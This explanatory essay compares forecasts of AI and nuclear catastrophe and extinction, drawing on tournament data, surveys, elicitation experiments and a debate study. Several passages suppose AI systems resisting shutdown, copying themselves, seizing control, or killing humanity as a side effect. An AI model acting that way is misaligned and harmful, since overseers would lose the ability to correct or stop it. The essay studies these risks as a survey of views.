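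The tournament participants with the highest reciprocal scores were much more optimistic about surviving an AI catastrophe. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median forecasts were 1.82 percent for an AI catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction, a ratio of about 5 percent, compared with 18 percent for superforecasters as a whole. Their figure for AI extinction is barely above the 0.074 percent that all superforecasters gave for extinction from nuclear weapons. For the top fifth of AI experts, the ratio was 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for all AI experts. These groups had only 16 and 5 members, and Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have scored well partly because they belong to a small community and already knew one another's opinions. Still, it would be unwise to treat 18 percent as a settled view even among superforecasters.

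### What experts and superforecasters disagreed about

The same division shows where experts and superforecasters disagreed. On nuclear weapons, they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The nuclear experts' median for a catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was more than seven times as high, so the implied probabilities of extinction given a catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly four. On AI, they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. The experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and about eight times for extinction, so the implied conditional probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.4.

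The Forecasting Research Institute similarly suggests, based on the nuclear figures, that participants disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. The teams' written reasons support this. Some participants thought that even a limited exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. The doubters pointed out that nobody has tested the models. Modellers use soot from volcanic eruptions in place of soot from burning cities, and the results depend on the number, type, place and season of the explosions. One team added that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, though it could not tell whether the frightening models had led to the campaigning or the other way round.

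Disagreement about base rates affected only the first step, estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Most participants who looked for a base rate put it at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the estimate tenfold or more. Participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War, but they also had to guess how close each one had come to war.

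Participants agreed more widely that killing a tenth of humanity would be hard. Many thought it would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some ruled out terrorism because no terrorist group could plausibly acquire hundreds of warheads. Extinction would be harder still, for the geographical reasons already described.

Participants also argued that people in remote places would survive an AI catastrophe. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes may number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. On this view, an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no more reason to hunt down such people than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Others argued that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of something else, such as removing oxygen from the air to stop metal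 from corroding or cooling the planet so that its computers ran better.

Living far from a city would not protect people from either, and such changes, unlike the soot of a nuclear winter, could be permanent. This may be why the implied conditional probability was so much higher for AI. Participants who thought such an AI was far-fetched could still rely on the geographical argument.

Earlier group estimates showed the same pattern. In a 2008 survey at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom found an estimated 1 percent chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100, roughly twice the figure from the tournament's nuclear experts. For superintelligent AI, the estimate was 5 percent both for a disaster that kills a billion people and for extinction. Taken literally, those figures mean that nobody would survive an AI disaster that killed a billion people. The respondents probably thought of superintelligence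 as a danger that either kills everyone or does not arise.

### The nuclear specialists of 2024

The tournament's expert medians on nuclear risk come from 13 people. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 experts in 2024, and the survey's size alone makes it valuable. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree, and most worked at universities or think tanks. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires. As the first section reported, the median probability given for large-scale nuclear war before 2045 was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among 41 superforecasters.

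The experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 1 percent or less, and another quarter at 18.5 percent or more. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Participants with low forecasts emphasised that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that most leaders are rational enough to fear retaliation. Some added that killing even 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities. Participants with high forecasts pointed to tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control.

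Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change these estimates:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, median expert | Effect on the expert's estimate of large-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | Roughly doubles |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | Rises by half |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills at least 500 | 5% | Triples |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | Quadruples |
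| Accidental nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | No change |

About half the experts would raise their forecasts after an accidental detonation, but roughly 15 percent of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might persuade governments to make their arsenals safer. The median expert would halve the estimate if governments adopted six measures, including a secure communications network for crises.

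Williams and colleagues asked about the chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, not whether anyone would survive it. A comparison with the tournament shows that such low forecasts can be unreliable. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.83 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Williams and colleagues convert this to 0.063 percent a year, which would be about 1.3 percent over the 21 years to 2045. The superforecasters of 2024 gave only a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill 10 million people over the same 21 years. The 2024 figure should be larger, probably several times larger, because its threshold is far lower.

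The groups had different members and the date had changed, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But together the two surveys imply that every large-scale nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity, which hardly anyone believes. The experts' figures are more consistent with each other. Their 2022 forecast works out to about 2.5 percent by 2045, half of the 5 percent that the larger panel gave for the smaller war.

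Thresholds matter in the same way in estimates from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. In 2024 seven of its members estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave 23 percent for war of any kind, 12 percent for a third world war and 10 percent for AI, with individual answers for AI ranging from 1 to 40 percent. These figures are high, but the threshold is low, at about an eight-hundredth of the one for a global catastrophe. The categories also overlap.

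### How the speed of AI progress changes the forecasts

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about catastrophe.

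The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two of the scenarios that panel members considered. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

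| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent separately. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. Calculating each respondent's share before taking the median avoids the problem with the tournament's ratios.

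The panel answered questions only about catastrophe. Turning its 10 percent median for the rapid scenario into an estimate of extinction requires the probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which has to come from another source. The chance of extinction would be 2.5 percent using the 25 percent implied by the tournament's AI experts, and 0.5 percent using the 5 percent implied by the superforecasters who scored highest. In the slow scenario, the same two assumptions give 0.5 and 0.1 percent. Someone could therefore accept the panel's highest median and still put extinction from AI at 1 or 2 percent.

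The lower conditional probability may suit these forecasts better. Experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If they counted wars and pandemics in which AI only played a part, many of their AI catastrophes would probably leave survivors, like the AI-triggered war that Marcus imagined. Experts who attributed less of the risk to AI disagreed and considered the other dangers substantial on their own.

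The two scenarios can't be reliably averaged because there is no good figure for how likely each one is. The institute initially reported a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. In November 2025 a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. They had predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23 percent. The institute corrected its wording. An expert who was 90 percent sure that progress would not be rapid might still have answered about 23 percent, to allow for colleagues who would judge the same evidence differently.

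The panel seems less alarmed than the AI experts of 2022, whose median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent without assuming rapid progress. The difference probably has more to do with who took part, since four more years of fast progress are unlikely to have reassured everyone. The 2022 experts had stronger links to effective altruism than most specialists probably have.

Panel members also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70 percent and the median expert at 62 percent. So superforecasters do not generally think AI is harmless, though in 2022 they were far more sceptical than experts that it would kill a tenth of humanity. Panel members most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into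 critical infrastructure. Some thought such events would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### What accuracy on short-range questions can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could score some of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat either of two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

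Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this question and three on language models' test scores, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups overestimated progress on green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

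These results bear on one part of the extinction estimate, the chance that somebody builds very powerful AI in time, so they might seem a reason to prefer the AI experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Hadshar reports a post-tournament survey that shows how much this part matters. Participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median risk by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts.

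So a typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would more than quadruple her estimate and still put humanity's chance of surviving the century at 99 percent. Expecting slow technological progress explains only part of the low figure. The rest depends on whether the AI would be hostile or careless, whether people could stop it and whether anyone would be out of its reach, and a mathematics contest provides little evidence about any of these.

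The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. However, the announcement of the tournament's results reported that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger suggests that such people may simply believe the world is more fragile. Such a belief could affect estimates of both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of surviving one, and evidence such as test scores or the price of hydrogen would not correct it.

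More questions will have answers in 2030, but the forecasts of catastrophe will still be almost impossible to judge. The median superforecaster gave a 99.5 percent chance that no nuclear catastrophe would happen by 2030, and the median nuclear expert gave 99 percent. If none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecaster by a ratio of 99.5 to 99, or about 1.005. Even a century without a nuclear catastrophe would favour the superforecaster by only 96 to 92, or about 1.04. A rule that always predicted no change would do better than both until a catastrophe happened.

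The conditional extinction probability is even harder to check. Years without a catastrophe provide no evidence about who would survive one, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecast. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions resolved within six months. Those questions were about elections, wars and epidemics, which had many precedents.

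Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Its participants answered in percentages, and members of the public gave far lower estimates when the institute asked them for odds rather than percentages.

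## Experiments on wording and debate between forecasters

If people give far lower answers in odds than in percentages, a forecaster who reports a 2 percent chance of extinction might have reported 1 in 50,000 when asked for odds. Researchers have tried to find out how much of the spread in estimates comes from the wording of the question and how much from differences in belief. Some asked similar people similar questions in different words. Others brought together people who disagreed and had them debate until they could explain why they disagreed.

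### Odds against percentages

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how the wording of a question affected the public's estimates. Bridget Williams, who helped to write up the tournament's results, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Some gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, as the tournament's participants did. Others gave it as odds, after seeing the odds of some very unlikely events. The median answer was 5 percent in the first group and about 1 in 15 million in the second, though some accounts give 1 in 30 million. Either way, the second group's median was roughly a million times lower.

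The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples together, so the result does not show which mattered. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader suspected the examples and proposed a test with two groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a newborn becoming US president (0.00001 percent), and the other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). A more sceptical reader expected odds to lower the answers even without rare examples, arguing that people see odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in things like elections. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 would therefore sound high, while 0.1 percent would sound low.

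The experts and superforecasters in the tournament may be less influenced by wording than the public. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. The sceptical reader agreed, but replied that the effect on both groups could still be large. Asking for odds might lower superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold, which would still be less than the millionfold difference among the public.

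Those invented reductions would lower the tournament's medians for extinction from AI from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters, and from 3 percent to about 1 in 330,000 for AI experts. Both would be negligible, and the eightfold gap between the groups would nearly disappear.

An effect of that size seems unlikely for superforecasters, because they readily gave very small percentages. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.0001 percent (one in a million) by 2030 and 0.38 percent by 2100. Someone who gives those answers is probably not treating 1 percent as the smallest number available, but people who fill in a survey in a few minutes may well be.

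The percentage format could also distort the conditional probability of extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4 percent and the chance of nuclear extinction is one in a million, which means 1 catastrophe in 40,000 would kill everyone. If asked for percentages, she might enter 4 percent for catastrophe and 0.1 percent for extinction, because 0.1 already looks tiny. Her answers would imply that 1 catastrophe in 40 kills everyone. If percentages inflate the smallest probabilities most, they make catastrophes look less survivable than forecasters think they are.

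### Three questions for AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller effect of wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked different groups of respondents one of three versions of a question about extinction. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the time span differed.

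| Cause and time span | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so ruin from that cause can't be more likely than ruin from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances in general. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. The same two questions had the same medians in a smaller survey in 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

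A factor of two is small compared with the public's factor of a million, but all three versions asked for percentages, so they can't show what would have happened with odds. Grace and colleagues discuss the public experiment and say that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though quantitative training might reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it less likely that better examples would radically lower the answers.

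Forecasts of dates depended much more on the wording. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so the two questions may describe the same event, even though the dates are nearly seventy years apart. Asking for the year in which a probability would reach 50 percent also gave much earlier dates than asking for the probability by a given year.

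These dates seem to have little influence on the answers about extinction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the medians in the table's first two rows did not change. The hundred-year deadline also made almost no difference. Perhaps researchers think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or perhaps many paid little attention to the deadline.

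A bigger problem is that every version of the question combines extinction with disempowerment. The 5 percent median is therefore consistent with a 1 percent estimate for extinction alone, and it provides no evidence about how many AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

The choice of average also matters. In the general version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could correctly report either figure as the average.

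### Who answers, and what they already know

An almost identical question produced a median ten times as high at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was in the 40 to 60 percent range.

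Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", so anyone who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4 percent. But people who attend an evening talk on that subject are probably more worried than most, and this may explain more of the difference than the wording does.

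After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median had risen to the 60 to 80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, the pattern suggests that a single presentation can change newcomers' estimates a lot but has little effect on people who already have a view.

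Many AI researchers are newcomers in this sense. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and received 111 responses. Field asked how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", a central argument for AI risk, which holds that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

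Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while others saw future systems as agents that might resist. Respondents who knew the safety literature leaned towards the second view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

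Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments, but his evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. It is also unclear which causes which, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave participants one of four short readings, including an ordinary news article for comparison, their opinions barely shifted and he could not tell the readings' effects apart.

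Some respondents accepted the idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than knew the term. None of the nine statements that Field asked them to rate concerned whether anyone would survive a catastrophe, so a respondent could have agreed with every warning and still thought extinction very unlikely.

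### Different answers to the same question

Wording cannot easily explain disagreement among people who answered the same question in the same format. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts' estimates were closer together, ranging from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. Estimates of nuclear extinction generally varied less than those of AI extinction.

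The figure of 100 billion exaggerates the disagreement in one respect. Two forecasters who put the risk at one in a million and one in a trillion differ by a factor of a million, but both expect humanity to survive AI, and the difference hardly matters in practice. A disagreement between 0.1 and 50 percent is much more important, although those estimates differ by a factor of only 500.

Some superforecasters consider extinction from AI practically impossible and others consider it a serious danger, so their median of 0.38 percent does not represent a view that most of them roughly share.

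### Eight weeks of argument

To find out why such people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the debate study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

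Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
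| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that March.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Temperament may have contributed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute treats both as ideas for further research.

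Scholars with rival theories also often fail to converge when they work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of such projects, grouped participants' accounts of whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run experiments together, whereas the forecasters in the debate were arguing about an event that nobody can test.

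### Four sources of disagreement

The groups agreed about one thing that might have been expected to divide them. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they disagreed mainly about four other matters:

1. How long it will take for AI to be far more capable than humans in every relevant field.
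2. How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
3. Whether killing all living humans will remain difficult for an advanced AI.
4. How well society will respond to the dangers.

Moderate disagreements on several matters can combine into a large difference between final estimates. The concerned group's final median was about 167 times the sceptics'. If the estimate were the product of four factors, one for each matter, and the concerned group's figure for each were 3.6 times the sceptics', its estimate would be 168 times as high, without anyone holding an extreme opinion on any of the four. This is only an illustration, since Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure the factors in this way, but it shows why it is hard to close the gap by settling one argument.

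The difficulty of killing everyone affects the conditional probability of extinction, and the study's definition made it especially important. If an AI seized control and several billion people lived on in a working economy, the outcome would not count as an existential catastrophe, however little say they had in their future. Two forecasters could therefore agree that the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent and still appear to belong to opposite camps. If one thought 90 percent of takeovers would end in extinction or permanent collapse, her estimate of existential catastrophe would be 18 percent. If the other thought only 1 takeover in 200 would end that way, his estimate would be 0.1 percent.

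The sceptics thought that extinction would remain difficult. Some argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as intelligence. They expected many tasks to still require people even after AI could do most mental work. An AI would then have a reason to keep some people alive, at least until it could maintain its own power stations and computers. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely.

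The concerned group started from the history of other species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Humans did this to large mammals on most continents. This comparison answers the objection that an AI would have no motive to hunt down every last person, because early humans had no plan to exterminate mammoths. It is less persuasive about speed, because those extinctions took thousands of years and the forecasts were for 2100. Many smaller animals also survived, so a sceptic could accept the comparison and still expect people to be alive in 2100.

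Expectations about survival cannot fully explain the sceptics' low estimate, though. Participants also said when they expected AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects humans to remain in charge for another four centuries has ruled out most routes to an AI takeover before 2100, so their estimate depends little on whether people would survive one.

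### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in the study are questions about the near future, usually resolved by 2030, whose answers would change a person's estimate of the long-run danger. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example to show how useful a good crux might be. A concerned participant puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25 percent and finds a question that has a 20 percent chance of resolving as "yes". Her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if the answer is yes and rise to 29.7 percent if it is no.

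The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, has to equal the estimate she holds now:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

If the average were lower, she would already expect to lower her estimate and should do so immediately. The rule also explains why a surprising "yes" would move her estimate by almost 19 percentage points, while the "no" she expects would move it by less than 5.

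In the matching example, a sceptic starts by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 percent and the chance of a "yes" at 20 percent. A "yes" would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 3.37 percent, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41 percent. Even if his estimate more than tripled, he would still put humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe above 96 percent.

These questions are less informative than the large jumps suggest. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The concerned participant's uncertainty about the catastrophe starts at about 0.81 bits and will average 0.77 after they learn the answer to the question, a reduction of about 5 percent. The sceptic's falls by about 9 percent. These reductions are consistent with the study's finding that at least half of each group had a question 5 to 10 percent as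 informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theory rarely persuaded sceptics, but they said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if the danger failed to appear after years of progress.

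Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Some questions would probably widen it. Most questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and many about its progress, were not strong cruxes for either group.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views. A discovery that made it easier to kill people in remote places might alarm the sceptics more, since many of their reasons for optimism depend on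 this being hard.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though some might want to fit in. If everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a group may keep an estimate for longer than its members' individual reasons justify.

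### What a reported 1 or 2 percent may mean

A low estimate may be partly a result of how the question was asked. This is most plausible when the person answered quickly, had not thought about the subject before and had to give a percentage. Such a person may write 1 percent to mean "very unlikely" when they would have given 1 in 100,000 just as readily, so the number may be far higher than what they believe. Asking about extinction and disempowerment together also raises the answer, and even a careful respondent can't correct for that.

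Even when a question is carefully worded, the meaning of a forecast can be unclear if the forecaster knows very little. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a star will come up, because only one star is certain. But if the question is whether a star could come up, four in six is also reasonable. Lohn argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk and recommends reporting both kinds of figure. A forecaster who says 1 percent might mean that she has positive evidence for only that much but can't rule out 20 percent.

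Questions with a shorter deadline can miss further agreement between the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The careers charity 80,000 Hours concluded in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

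The longer period can't explain all of this agreement. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the sceptics' 0.12 percent by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5 percent over a thousand years, a twentieth of the 30 percent they gave for the broader set of outcomes. They must have expected the yearly risk to rise later, which fits their median date of 2450, or put much of the 30 percent on outcomes that leave survivors, and they probably did both. A future with billions of miserable people would count towards the 30 percent but, in most cases, not towards the 0.12 percent.

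Forecasters still disagree substantially when they answer the same question with the same deadline. The debaters shared a precise definition and had weeks to correct misunderstandings, yet their final estimates differed by a factor of 167. When people this informed give an estimate of 1 or 2 percent, they probably do believe that AI is unlikely to kill everyone this century, even if nobody should trust the exact figure.

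People who hold this view can still be considerably alarmed. One sceptic in the debate wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. Such a disaster would kill about 5 billion people and leave more than 3 billion alive.

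## The nuclear record: estimating whether a war happens

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, but they have one nuclear war, which included the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. Despite this gap, Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the chance of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 percent a year, which would give a child born today a better than even chance of seeing one in their lifetime. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, concludes that the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50 percent, which also works out at just over 1 percent a year.

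The 81 years without nuclear use are consistent with these estimates. If the chance of use were 1 percent every year, the chance of 81 years without any would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or 44 percent. At 0.25 percent a year, it would be 82 percent. The record therefore supports the lower rate over the higher one by a factor of less than two.

### The arithmetic of an event that hasn't happened

Some participants in the 2022 tournament used the rule of three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If an event has not happened in n years, its yearly probability is probably below 3 divided by n. For 81 years, that upper bound is 3.7 percent. If the true probability were higher, 81 years without the event would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The true probability could also be far lower, even a thousandth of that bound.

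Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event next year. It starts by assuming that every yearly probability between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, then adjusts for what has happened. After s events in n years, the estimate is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With no nuclear weapons used in war in 81 years, that is 1 in 83, or about 1.2 percent.

To extend the rule to 2100, we have to update the estimate each year, because every further year without use lowers it slightly. The chance of no use is 82/83 in the first year, 83/84 in the second, and so on up to 155/156 in the seventy-fourth. When these are multiplied, most terms cancel, leaving 82/156, or 53 percent. The chance of at least one use in the next 74 years is therefore about 47 percent. Holding the rate at 1.2 percent throughout would give 59 percent.

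Much of that 47 percent comes from the starting assumption, which matters almost as much as the record when there is so little data. It treats a yearly risk of 90 percent as just as plausible as one of 1 percent, which few people who knew anything about nuclear weapons would have believed. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities. It halves the estimate for next year to 0.6 percent and cuts the 74-year estimate to about 28 percent.

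Counting the 1945 bombings as one nuclear war gives a rate of 1 in 81 years, or 1.2 percent a year. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett argue in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) that this count is a poor guide. The Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and only one country had them when it ended, so that country could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. They add that the risk changes with political circumstances, and that the count ignores times when war nearly happened.

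### Which war each figure describes

The 3.7 and 1.2 percent figures refer to any use of a nuclear weapon in war, even one that killed a few soldiers. The nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 gave a 5 percent chance of a large-scale nuclear war, one that kills at least 10 million people, before 2045. Spread over about 20 years, that is roughly 0.25 percent a year.

| Source of the figure | Event | Rate per year |
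|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Any use in war | Below 3.7% |
| Laplace's rule | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A use that kills more than 1,000 people, by 2030 | About 0.5% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths, before 2045 | About 0.25% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | About 0.11% |

These figures could all be right. If the chance that nuclear weapons are used is 1.2 percent a year, and one use in five grows into a large-scale war, the chance of a large-scale war is 0.24 percent a year, close to the 2024 experts' figure.

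The formulas give the same probability for any event that has not happened over the same period. A large-scale nuclear war has not happened in 81 years, and neither has a nuclear global catastrophe, so Laplace's rule gives 1.2 percent for each of them too. The three estimates together would mean that every use of a nuclear weapon kills a tenth of humanity. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the broadest event, any use of a nuclear weapon, and to estimate separately how often it would escalate.

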